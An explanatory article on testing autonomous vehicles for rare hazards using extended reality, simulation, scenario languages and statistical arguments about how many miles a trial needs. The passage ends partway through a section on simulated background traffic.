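# Testing AI systems for rare hazards in extended reality instead of long real-world trials

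## What is extended-reality validation?

Extended-reality validation tests AI systems that act in the physical world, especially driverless cars. Testers expose a real machine or a real person to simulated hazards and watch what happens. "Extended reality" (XR) covers virtual, augmented and mixed reality, which range from replacing everything a person or machine perceives to adding a few computer-generated objects to a real scene.

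One such test took place at Mcity, a closed track for automated vehicles at the University of Michigan. The only real car on the track was a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program. A traffic simulation synchronized with the Lincoln supplied all the other road users. The Lincoln was heading south through a junction on a green light when a virtual car from the west ran the red. The Lincoln slowed down but still hit it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who ran the test and reported it in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, acknowledge that the Lincoln had the right of way but think it should have driven more cautiously, which could have avoided the collision.

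Nobody could responsibly stage that event with a person driving the second car, and waiting for it on public roads takes too long. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show that a driverless car kills no more often than human drivers do. Other road users would bear the risk of any failures during that driving. Testers can create a virtual hazard whenever they need one, without injuring anyone.

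A test programme needs plenty of ordinary traffic as well as hazards such as red-light runners, because rare failures can happen in ordinary situations. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the method behind the Mcity test, cites a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand.

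Most of the research is on automated driving. A smaller amount covers robots, trains, ships and drones, and one of the researchers behind the Mcity method has named medical robotics and aerospace as further candidates.

### Terms

Validation means judging whether a given version of a system is fit for its intended use, whereas training means changing the system to improve it. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the same virtual hazards serve both and validation now involves some training of its own. Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), an announcement of earlier track experiments, describes virtual drivers that researchers had trained to make dangerous moves. That training changes the virtual drivers and leaves the car under test unchanged. The announcement also describes training cars on such encounters as a future use. This is a good use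 of them, but it doesn't assess whether the car is fit for use.

Developers use verdicts to fix faults. In simulation, Liu and colleagues found that Autoware could get stuck in a small roundabout when another car edged in at one relative position, and Autoware's developers fixed the problem. A repair changes the system, so some of the earlier evidence may no longer hold for it.

The *system under test* is the AI system whose behaviour the testers are judging, together with any hardware it controls during the test. For the red-light run, the Mcity team bypassed Autoware's perception module, which turns camera, radar and laser data into a list of nearby objects, and gave the software the virtual cars' exact positions instead. The test therefore covered decisions and control in a real car, including its brakes, but not whether the Lincoln's sensors would have detected the red-light runner. The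 Mcity platform can also feed in camera images with virtual cars drawn into them, which would bring perception back into the test.

A *scenario* describes a place, its conditions, the actors in it and how they behave over time. Steimle, Menzel and Maurer (2021), in *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches*, distinguish three levels of detail:

- A functional scenario is a description in words: a car runs a red light while the system under test has green.
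- A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and their ranges, such as the speed of the offending car and its distance from the junction.
- A concrete scenario fixes a value for every parameter, say 50 km/h and 30 metres, so that a tester can run it.

In one proposed terminology, a scenario contains no pass criteria, and a *test case* is a scenario plus at least one criterion for evaluating the result. In one part of the Mcity programme, the team ran each case three times and counted a collision in any run as a failure.

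The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. Under a draft UN regulation on automated driving, manufacturers would state the domain's geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and expected traffic, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). For the Mcity tests, the domain was ordinary city driving in the United States, by day, in sunny or cloudy weather, with a 30 mph speed limit, so a crash in snow would have fallen outside it.

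An ODD lists what can happen without giving any idea of how often. That is the job of the *operational profile*, a probability distribution over scenarios as they occur in actual use. Liu and colleagues have no separate name for it, but their "naturalistic driving environment" plays the same part. Write P(x) for the probability of scenario x in real traffic and P(crash | x) for the probability that the system crashes once it is in that scenario. The overall crash probability is then the sum, over all scenarios, of the two multiplied together:

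P(crash) = Σ P(x) · P(crash | x)

Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets a red-light runner at one junction in 100,000 and crashes half the time. Red-light runners then account for one crash per 200,000 junctions. A test track with a red-light runner at every second junction would produce one crash per four junctions. Without the profile of how often such encounters happen on real roads, nobody could convert that figure into a real-world crash rate.

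The last term is *closed-loop testing*, in which the system's own actions change what it meets next. When the Lincoln braked, the simulation received its new position, the virtual traffic responded, and the software received an updated picture. The alternative is to play recorded sensor data to the software and look at what it decides. The recording cannot respond, so the footage continues at the old speed even if the software orders full braking. Replay can therefore show whether the software detected a pedestrian, but not whether the car would have stopped in time. Lambertenghi and colleagues point to studies in which offline evaluations, such as replay, disagreed with online, closed-loop ones about which inputs cause failures.

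### From pure simulation to the open road

Extended reality falls in the middle of a range of tests. In *software-in-the-loop* testing, only the AI software is real. In *vehicle-in-the-loop* testing, a real vehicle moves while its sensor input is entirely simulated. *Mixed-reality testing* adds virtual objects to what a real, moving machine senses. Tests with physical dummies come next, followed by *supervised real-world trials*, in which a human stands ready to take over, and then deployment.

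The table compares them by whether each component is real, simulated or emulated, a distinction taken from *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (Steimle, Weber and Maurer, 2021). Emulated components are physical stand-ins, such as a car-shaped balloon.

| Type of test | Surroundings | Other actors | Sensing | Vehicle motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
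| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Simulated, while the car drives on an empty track or a test bench | Simulated | Simulated | Real |
| Mixed reality | Real track | Virtual, sometimes alongside real ones | Real, with virtual objects merged in | Real |
| Virtual reality with human participants | Simulated | Real people, in a virtual scene | Usually simulated | Usually simulated |
| Track with dummies | Real track | Emulated | Real | Real |
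| Supervised real-world trial | Real | Real | Real | Real, with a human ready to intervene |
| Deployment | Real | Real | Real | Real |

Software-in-the-loop tests are the easiest to run in bulk. Before taking Autoware to the track, Liu and colleagues ran it for about 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity on rented cloud computers. They also tested it in simulation on 14 basic driving skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in, and it passed six.

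Testing with a real vehicle in the loop includes the effects of real brakes, tyres and delays. In the typical set-up described in *Dynamic Vehicle-in-the-Loop*, a car drives on an empty track while its driving software responds to a virtual world generated by the driving simulator CARLA. Weiguo et al., in *An Augmented Reality-Based Proving Ground Vehicle-in-the-Loop Test Platform*, object that purely virtual input leaves out the effects of clutter, noise, temperature and weather on sensors. They instead add virtual obstacles to real sensor data, the approach shown in the mixed-reality row of the table.

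Testers who use dummies don't need to fake sensor data, because the car's sensors detect a solid object. At Mcity, Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving software against a dummy car that turned left across its path and a dummy child that crossed the street away from any crosswalk. Each dummy rode on a robotic platform low enough for a car to drive over. The Tesla passed all ten cases. Ten cases at about 20 mph provide very little evidence about rare failures, and the researchers present them only as a demonstration that the procedure works.

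Unlike the Lincoln test, the Tesla test has the advantage of needing no access to the car's software. The team attached a satellite positioning unit to the Tesla to time the dummies' movements, but sent the car no data. Feeding virtual traffic to the Lincoln required access to its software, which is easy to get with an open-source program and presumably much harder with a commercial one unless the manufacturer helps. But each robotic platform carries only one dummy, and the team judged platforms impractical for a whole town's traffic.

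No testing method in the table is best on every criterion. In *Modes of Automated Driving System Scenario Testing*, Antkiewicz and colleagues (2020) ran six scenarios with the University of Waterloo's automated car, involving pedestrians, other vehicles and debris on the road. They compared real actors, dummies, simulation and mixed reality on eight criteria, including realism, cost, safety and the need for access to the system's internals, and recommended a mix. New UN rules likewise require manufacturers to use simulation, track tests and real-world trials (UN News, 2026).

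### Why the labels are not enough

Researchers use the names in the first column loosely. For example, the car in the Lincoln test drove on a real track, as in mixed reality, but every other road user in its software's input came from a simulator, as in vehicle-in-the-loop testing. Liu and colleagues call the platform augmented reality. Mcity's *Combining real and virtual worlds improves driverless vehicle testing* (2018), which announced the method, also used that term, but the 2023 announcement uses "mixed reality". Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Source Human-in-the-Loop Digital Twin Testbed for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, list Mcity as a purely physical facility, though they say that they count only a platform's native capabilities.

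The term "digital twin" is also used inconsistently. In the classical sense, as Dong and colleagues explain, it means a virtual copy of a physical thing that stays synchronised with the original. The car that ran the red light was not a digital twin in this sense, because it had no physical original. But *VP-AutoTest* (2025), a paper on "virtual-physical fusion" testing, groups digital twins with mixed and augmented reality as ways of building the same kind of test environment.

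The remedy is to name the components. Lambertenghi and colleagues, who mapped 235 studies of the reality gap (the difference between simulated and real results), found that the usual labels do not settle which parts of a test are real. They record six parts separately:

- the road and its conditions
- the other actors
- perception
- localisation, meaning the car's estimate of its own position
- actuation, meaning steering, brakes and vehicle dynamics
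- the computer and driving software

Steimle and colleagues split a test into ten parts and argue that even calling a part "simulated" is too vague. A test bench may offer both a simple and a more elaborate computer model of how a car handles, and the simple one may be good enough for one test case but misleading in another. They therefore describe results as "sufficiently valid" rather than "valid", meaning that the set-up is good enough for a stated purpose.

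### A virtual hazard or a virtual machine

In every example so far except one row of the table, testers show virtual things to a machine. In that row, they show a virtual machine to a person, who may wear a headset and stand at a virtual kerb as a virtual driverless car approaches, or work beside a virtual robot.

Wienrich and Latoschik (2021), in *eXtended Artificial Intelligence*, make the case for this second use. They distinguish it from the use of AI to improve virtual worlds, which goes by a similar name. They are interested in XR as a laboratory for studying how people deal with AI, because building many versions of a real robot or car costs too much, while a virtual one is easy to alter. In one of their two experiments, people met a robot in an industrial setting, and the researchers varied its ability to converse. In the other, people played a quiz game with a recommender system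 whose appearance varied.

Those experiments measured how people perceive an AI system, which is not in itself a safety test. An experiment tests safety when a person's reaction helps determine whether an accident happens, for example whether a pedestrian steps out or a driver takes the wheel in time. Such tests also need a different kind of realism from tests of driving software alone. The software needs input in the right form at the right moment, while a person needs to behave in the headset roughly as they would in the street, despite knowing that the virtual car cannot hurt them.

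Some test beds combine both uses. Dong and colleagues built one at Tsinghua University in Beijing with a model road layout at 1:14 scale. Driving algorithms and people with steering wheels and pedals can control either miniature cars or virtual ones, and all the vehicles share one space and respond to each other in real time. In experiments with lines of closely spaced cars, some driven by people and some automated, the team recorded collisions that would have been very hard to arrange at full size.

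## How long must a real-world trial run to measure a rare failure?

The most direct way to find a driverless car's failure rate is to let it drive in real traffic and count the failures. The rarer the failures, the further it has to drive, and a short calculation gives the minimum distance.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a car has a probability p of crashing in any one mile, and that what happens in one mile has no bearing on the next. The probability of getting through n miles without a crash is then (1 − p)^n. Testers don't want to pass a dangerous car that got lucky, so they make n large enough that a car with crash rate p would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

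(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The top of that fraction is about −3, and for small p the bottom is almost exactly −p, so

n ≈ 3/p

If the car covers that distance without crashing, testers can say with 95% confidence that its crash rate is no higher than p.

Liu and colleagues put the human crash rate in Michigan at 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, or one crash every 333,000 miles. Showing that an automated vehicle matches that rate takes about 1 million crash-free miles, which a fleet of 100 cars could cover by driving 10,000 miles each. Deaths are much rarer, at close to 10⁻⁸ per mile in the United States, so the same formula gives 300 million miles.

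If the car crashes once during the trial, the trial has to run longer. The probability of at most one crash in n miles is (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1), which falls to 5% when n is about 4.7/p. For the Michigan rate that means 1.6 million miles instead of 1 million, and for the death rate about 470 million instead of 300 million. Testers also have to decide in advance how many crashes to allow. If they stop at 3/p miles when there have been no crashes but continue to 4.7/p when there has been one, the car has two chances to pass, and one with crash rate p would pass nearly 8% of the time.

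Requiring 3/p miles without a crash keeps out most dangerous cars, but it also rejects many decent ones. A car twice as safe as the benchmark has only a 22% chance of passing, and even a car ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time.

### *Driving to Safety*

The best-known version of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Using the 2013 US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated that a trial would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would cover about 22 million miles a year, so the trial would take 12.5 years.

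A real fleet would eventually kill someone, so the paper also calculates how far it would have to drive to estimate its fatality rate to within 20%, and to show that this rate was 20% lower than that of human drivers. In the table, "power" is the chance that a trial detects a real improvement.

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
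|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than this, with no failures in the trial | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Both trials compare the car with a human driver, but the 275-million-mile trial assumes the car causes no deaths, while the 11-billion-mile trial has to distinguish two similar death counts. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and a car 20% safer would cause about 99. Chance alone moves a count of that size up or down by about 10, so the gap of 25 is just wide enough to be convincing. Over 275 million miles, the expected counts would be 3.0 and 2.4, too close to tell apart.

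Halving the difference between the two failure rates roughly quadruples the required distance. For a car only 5% safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock calculated that the test would require 215 billion miles, which would take their hypothetical fleet nearly 10,000 years.

They describe even these figures as optimistic, because they treated the human rate as exactly known. People fail to report many crashes, and the human rate changes over time. The US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. But a regulator might need fewer miles if it were willing to accept a car that might be slightly worse than human drivers, because it expects the car to be better.

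Not everyone accepts such large numbers. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, calculated that fleets in California, the United States as a whole and China need only "millions" of miles to validate a fatal-crash target with 95% confidence, though a fleet in Sweden, where roads are very safe, needs 1.9 billion. "Millions" is imprecise, and a few million death-free miles would show very little on their own, since a car thirty times as deadly as the average American driver has better than one chance in three of covering 3 million miles without killing anyone.

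In an exchange on a system-safety mailing list, Derek Jones called the 400 years needed for the 8.8-billion-mile trial silly, because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would finish it in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to show that a car is safe enough before allowing it to operate on a large scale. A fleet of 100,000 cars would already need that permission. Jones is right that the number of years depends on an arbitrary fleet size, but the number of miles doesn't. By the end of 2024, driverless fleets had covered enough miles for Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers, though the data contained no fatal crash.

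### What breaks the arithmetic

All of these figures assume that p stays the same throughout the trial, but developers keep changing the software. RAND's hypothetical fleet covers about 1.8 million miles a month. If a new version came out every month, each version could pass the Michigan crash test but would complete less than 1% of the 275 million miles.

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) give one argument for adding up the miles driven by different software versions. Many cars have a simple backup system that brings them to a safe stop when the main software fails. If the backup largely determines the overall failure rate, changing the main software may barely affect that rate. Zhao and colleagues call this a first approximation, because new software produces new kinds of failure for the backup to catch.

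Conditions change too. A summer trial says little about winter, and a second city may have more roadworks or heavier traffic than the first.

The miles also need to be independent, which they often aren't. If a car misreads one odd junction, it will probably misread it every time, so a thousand laps of a route without that junction are much weaker evidence than a thousand miles on varied roads. Failures can also cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) presents a statistical model in which failures increase the amount of testing needed, and consecutive failures increase it further.

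Strigini accepts that the assumption of unchanging conditions is normally wrong, but still finds the 3/p calculation useful as a best case. If the miles driven don't support a safety claim even under that assumption, the claim is certainly too strong. The calculation is therefore a good way to reject safety claims but a poor way to certify them.

### Counting evidence from before the trial

The 3/p figure doesn't account for what a developer already knows about its car from design work, verification and simulation. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge. It starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the trial, and updates those probabilities as the miles accumulate. But few people could justify a complete prior, and when a trial contains no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior.

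*Conservative Bayesian inference* needs much less. In the version developed by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor mainly has to state a confidence θ that the car's failure rate is at or below some engineering goal ε. (There is also a floor, since a tyre can burst however good the software is.) Many different priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the least favourable answer. For a trial without failures, the worst case has two possibilities: either the car only just meets the goal ε, with probability θ, or it falls just short of the bound p that the assessor wants to prove. After n clean miles, the probability that the car meets the bound is at least

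θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives approximately

n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

In the main example, the goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, but the trial only has to prove that the car is as safe as human drivers. If prior confidence that the car meets the goal is 90%, the trial needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's 275 million, and if it is 10%, the trial needs 476 million. The formula gives RAND's figure when prior confidence is about 50%.

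The prior reduces the driving required, but it also supplies most of the final confidence. At θ = 90%, the 69 million miles raise confidence only from 90% to 95%, and at θ = 95% the formula requires no driving. The result therefore depends on whether the prior is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on verification of the backup system and the record of similar systems, and say that failure-free simulation would strengthen it. Simulated tests could therefore shorten a road trial. Still, it is hard to justify 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers before it has driven on public roads. Strigini, a co-author of the method, concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove with it.

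The conservative method has other drawbacks. No number of failure-free miles can support a claim that the failure rate is below ε, because the assessor stated no belief about rates below it. A single death also greatly increases the miles required. To show a rate of at most 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ per mile after one death, the conservative method needs 3.9 billion miles even with 90% prior confidence. An ordinary Bayesian analysis that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely needs 1.15 billion, which is the 4.7/p from the simple calculation.

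The method can also estimate how many more test miles a software update needs. Suppose version A has driven its 69 million clean miles and the developer releases version B. If the assessor is certain that B is at least as safe as A, B needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million, far more than A needed. This is because the assessor began with 90% confidence that A met the engineering goal, but for B has only the weaker belief that it is no worse than A.

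### Random simulation needs just as many miles

Simulation by itself does not reduce the number of miles needed to measure a rare failure. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that accumulating miles, on real or simulated roads, amounts to drawing scenarios at random from the operational profile. If each scenario has probability p of failure, the probability of seeing no failures in n scenarios is (1 − p)^n in both cases.

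Liu and colleagues built the ordinary traffic in the Mcity simulation to be as safe as real traffic. Its crash rate is 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, almost the same as Michigan's. A car tested in it therefore has to complete about a million crash-free miles to show that it matches that rate, as it would on the road.

Simulated miles are cheaper than road miles. Testers can also run many copies at once, keep the software version fixed and sample each trip independently, which removes several of the problems that make the calculations unreliable on real roads. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, when its cars had driven about 20 million on public roads. That is enough for some of the death-rate calculations, provided the miles come from one version of the software and a realistic mix of traffic.

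Independent testers have smaller budgets than large companies. The Mcity team's 3,500 simulated laps took about 936 hours on several cloud computers, or 16 minutes a lap. Even if each lap were two miles long, simulating a million miles at that pace would take 15 years. Liu and colleagues call brute-force mileage impractical even in simulation. That seems right for an outside assessor, but less obviously right for a large company.

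### The curse of rarity

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), Liu and Feng call the underlying problem the *curse of rarity*: dangerous events are so infrequent, among so many possible combinations of roads, weather and behaviour, that most data contain very little information about them. Liu and Feng argue that the problem is how rare these events are, rather than the shape of the distribution, which people in the industry often describe as a "long tail" of unusual events.

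Each mile without a crash makes a crash rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per mile less likely, but only by three parts in a million. One crash adds about 580,000 miles to the distance the trial must cover. Safer cars need longer trials, because halving the crash rate doubles the distance needed to measure it.

Rarity hampers training as well as measurement. A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters in the direction its training examples indicate. If only one example in a million involves danger, and the rest teach the network nothing about it, the useful signal is lost in noise. Liu and Feng prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the variance of the estimated direction is then at least a million times larger when training uses all the data than when it uses the dangerous examples alone. The same problem affects the virtual drivers that testers train to create hazards, because they almost never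 get to practise one in ordinary traffic.

Picking out the useful examples is hard. In an earlier version of the paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng warn against training a car to drive using only crashes, because it also needs to learn from near misses that it handled well. Even a recording of a crash may contain long stretches without danger.

Driving more random miles, real or simulated, doesn't raise the proportion that are dangerous. To raise it, testers have to create dangerous situations on purpose, then use importance sampling, which weights the results to estimate the real-world failure rate.

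## How are hazardous scenarios built?

Testers first choose which dangerous situation to stage, drawing ideas from crash records, recordings of ordinary driving, experts, official standards and automated search. Mixing these sources makes sense because each misses some hazards.

### Where the hazards come from

Crash records are an obvious place to start because they show what hurts people. Liu and colleagues used them to check their list of 14 driving skills, and the crash types it covers made up 63.3% of all crashes reported in Washtenaw County, Michigan, in 2021. But most crash records describe human failures, and driverless cars fail in different ways. They don't fall asleep, for example, and few people would get stuck in a roundabout as Autoware did. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) uses records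 of failures by automated cars. These are more relevant, but they exist only for systems already on the road. *KG-ASG* (2026) also lists disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the software, as a source. They can reveal trouble that never became a crash.

Driving logs contain near misses and plenty of ordinary traffic, and they show how often each situation occurs. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* describes a database of 33 million miles of human driving. The researchers drew about 300,000 segments from it, covering some 31,000 miles, and weighted dangerous moments differently from routine ones. The main weakness of logs is that dangerous events are rare in them, a problem known as the curse of rarity. Logs from driverless fleets are also biased because companies choose safe places to deploy first.

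Experts can imagine hazards that nobody has recorded. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) proposed functional scenarios for experts to discuss and add to during hazard analysis. Experts can still fail to think of some hazards, such as odd interactions between parts of the software.

Standards give testers ready-made scenarios and make results comparable. ISO 34502, for example, defines 24 critical motorway scenarios, 21 of which involve two vehicles. However, developers can prepare for a fixed list, and this one doesn't cover city streets.

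In automated search, a computer varies a scenario to find versions that end in a crash. This method can find faults that nobody suspected. But *PCASim* (2026) calls traditional search methods inefficient and prone to producing similar scenarios, and *ScenePilot* (2026) says that many of them don't strictly enforce the physics of vehicles and roads.

### One hazard at four levels

Whatever the source, testers have to turn an idea into something a computer can run. Between the functional and logical levels, many researchers now place a fourth, the *abstract scenario*. Here is one hazard, a cut-in, at all four levels:

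- Functional: a car in the next lane pulls in front of the system under test, leaving little room.
- Abstract: at the start, the other car is in the lane to the left and 5 to 15 metres ahead. At the end, it is in the same lane as the system under test and still ahead.
- Logical: the gap is between 5 and 15 metres and the closing speed between 0 and 10 m/s, perhaps with a probability for each value.
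- Concrete: the gap is 10 metres and the closing speed 8 m/s.

Abstract and logical scenarios look alike, and Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025) wrote *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* partly to clear up the confusion. A logical scenario leaves only the numbers open, while an abstract scenario states conditions that must hold and leaves open how the cars fulfil them, so the other car might brake, accelerate or hesitate on the way. They also point out that "concrete scenario" can mean either the starting conditions of a test or the complete record of what happened. In closed-loop testing, one set of starting conditions can produce many different records.

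Testers can turn a logical scenario into concrete ones by drawing values at random from its parameter ranges or by laying a grid over them. Dahmen, Osterloh and Roßmann (2023), in *Structured validation of AI-based systems by virtual testing in simulated test scenarios*, favour the grid. For a traffic jam driving assistant, they start with evenly spaced values and then add more wherever the results look interesting.

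### Scenario languages

OpenSCENARIO DSL, which the automotive standards body ASAM published in 2022, is a language for abstract scenarios. In a simplified form, it could express the cut-in like this:

```
scenario traffic.cut_in:
    ego: car
    other: car

    do parallel():
        ego.drive()
        other.drive() with:
            lane(left_of: ego, at: start)
            position([5..15]m, ahead_of: ego, at: start)
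            lane(same_as: ego, at: end)
            position([1..15]m, ahead_of: ego, at: end)
```

A declarative scenario description doesn't specify speeds or paths, so something has to choose them before the scenario can run. In *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026) present RoadLogic, which they call the first open-source program to do this automatically. RoadLogic converts the description into a chain of conditions, and a logic solver finds a rough plan that satisfies them on a grid of one-metre cells. A motion planner then turns the plan into driving that a real car could manage. Finally, a monitor checks the simulated run against the original description and rejects the run if it doesn't match.

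RoadLogic produced ten runs for each of seven descriptions, including overtaking and dodging a parked car. All the runs matched their descriptions, and most took only minutes to produce. But they were very similar, because the solver tends to make a new plan by changing the last step of the previous one. Randomly varying the starting distances and other inputs made the runs much more varied, though some then broke the description or never finished. Because RoadLogic forbids collisions in its plans, it supplies only the set-up for a hazard, and testers still have to find out whether their system can cope with it.

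A Scenic program instead defines a probability distribution, so a cut-in written in Scenic would draw the gap at random from a stated range. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) used Scenic to test a car that turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates and walks on. The program had three parameters: when the pedestrian sets off, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. The VerifAI toolkit drew values for all three, ran the simulation and recorded each case in a table of safe cases or a table of errors. The team later ran some of these cases on a real track.

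Language models can write the first draft of a scenario. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points to ChatScene, a 2024 system that draws on traffic rules and the causes of accidents. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), language models draft specifications in temporal logic, a notation for what must be true at which time. Because the notation is formal, a program can check whether a simulation matches the draft. Deciding whether the draft describes a danger worth testing still takes judgement.

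### The Michigan cut-in, step by step

Liu and colleagues turned recordings of real cut-ins into runnable tests. They treated the system under test as a black box and couldn't set its speed, so they controlled only the other car. That car kept a constant speed, changed lanes along a fixed curve and didn't react to anything. This left two parameters, the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds, both measured when the other car starts to move sideways.

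To learn which gaps and speeds occur in real traffic, the team extracted 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a set of driving recordings. They then graded each combination by how hard the car behind would have to brake.

Basic mechanics shows roughly how this works. If the car behind brakes at a constant rate a, it takes Δv/a seconds to get rid of a closing speed of Δv, and the gap shrinks by Δv²/(2a) in that time. To avoid a collision, the gap d must be at least that large, so the minimum braking is

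a = Δv²/(2d)

With a closing speed of 8 m/s and a gap of 10 metres, the car behind needs to brake at 8²/(2 × 10) = 3.2 m/s² to avoid a collision. This assumes that the car in front holds its speed and the car behind brakes immediately and steadily. If the car behind starts braking half a second late, the gap is down to 6 metres and it needs 5.3 m/s². After a full second it needs 16 m/s², far beyond what ordinary tyres can deliver.

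Liu and colleagues set the boundaries between five risk levels by looking at how hard human drivers braked in the recordings:

| Risk level | Braking needed | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 0.27 m/s² | At least 80% braked harder |
| Low | 0.27 to 1.96 m/s² | Between 10% and 80% braked harder |
| Medium | 1.96 to 4.41 m/s² | Between 1% and 10% braked harder |
| High | 4.41 to 7.06 m/s² | Fewer than 1% braked harder |
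| Infeasible | Over 7.06 m/s² | Beyond the grip of tyres on a dry road |

The example above, which requires braking at 3.2 m/s², is a medium-risk case. It would suit a motorway better than Mcity, where Autoware cruised at 8.3 m/s, so the other car would have to be almost stationary. A closing speed of 4 m/s and a gap of 2.5 metres require the same braking and are more realistic in a city.

The team discarded the trivial and infeasible cases and drew 36 from the remaining levels, sampling most densely where the risk was high. They assumed that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, but that cases must be more alike for this to hold as they get harder. This assumption is reasonable for braking distances but riskier for software, which can fail in isolated cases, as Autoware did in the roundabout.

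Autoware completed all 36 cases three times without a collision. This is less impressive given that the team calculated that only two of the 108 runs, as driven, had required braking harder than 2 m/s², even though most were of medium- or high-risk cases. Planned difficulty is evidently a poor guide to the difficulty a car actually faces, so testers should measure both.

### Searching for failures

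In the cut-in test, the researchers already knew which manoeuvre worried them. *Falsification* instead searches for any case in which the system breaks a stated safety rule. VerifAI, for example, can score each simulated run by how close it came to breaking the rule. An optimisation algorithm can then use the scores to choose new cases that are more likely to break it.

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid each other. The search found several categories of near mid-air collision, and the results contributed to the system's certification case.

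Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried the method on the planning software of a commercial driverless truck. In a simulation where another vehicle cut in front of the truck, a learning agent added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The agent scored higher for more probable errors. If a run ended without a crash, it received a penalty that grew with the closest distance between the vehicles. It therefore learned to cause crashes with errors that were as probable as it could make them.

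Random errors caused no crashes in 2,000 runs, although a simple driver model crashed in 40% of its runs. The trained agent made the truck crash in 94.6% of 300 runs.

The 94.6% measures how good the agent became at causing crashes, not how often the truck crashes, and a longer search or a different algorithm would give another number. The random runs are better evidence of frequency. By the 3/p rule, 2,000 runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the truck fails in no more than 0.15% of runs. But this applies only to that one cut-in and to an assumed distribution of sensor errors, which the researchers chose as an upper limit and did not measure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) likewise separates three tasks: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure.

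A search can't be relied on to find every kind of failure either. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification tends to converge on a single kind. Warner and colleagues also found that adaptive stress testing tended to repeat one pattern. They compared it with a method that trains a diffusion model, the kind of AI often used to generate images, to produce sequences of sensor errors. In each round, the method keeps the most dangerous 30% of the sequences and retrains the model on them. It caused only nine crashes in 300 runs, but the errors behind them were more varied and more probable than those from adaptive stress testing. Each crash cost about 52 cents in computing, against 2 cents for adaptive stress testing, which seems worth paying for a developer who wants to know what else might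 be wrong.

Long lists of failures also contain many near-duplicates. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) grouped failures by the order of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking and a collision. For each of the two simple driving programs it tested, about 200 failures fell into around 12 patterns.

### Traffic that behaves like people

The other car in the Michigan cut-in followed a script, but a test that lasts a whole trip needs background agents that respond to the system under test and to each other. The simplest agents follow an equation that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. These agents drive in a far more orderly way than people do and rarely create hazards.

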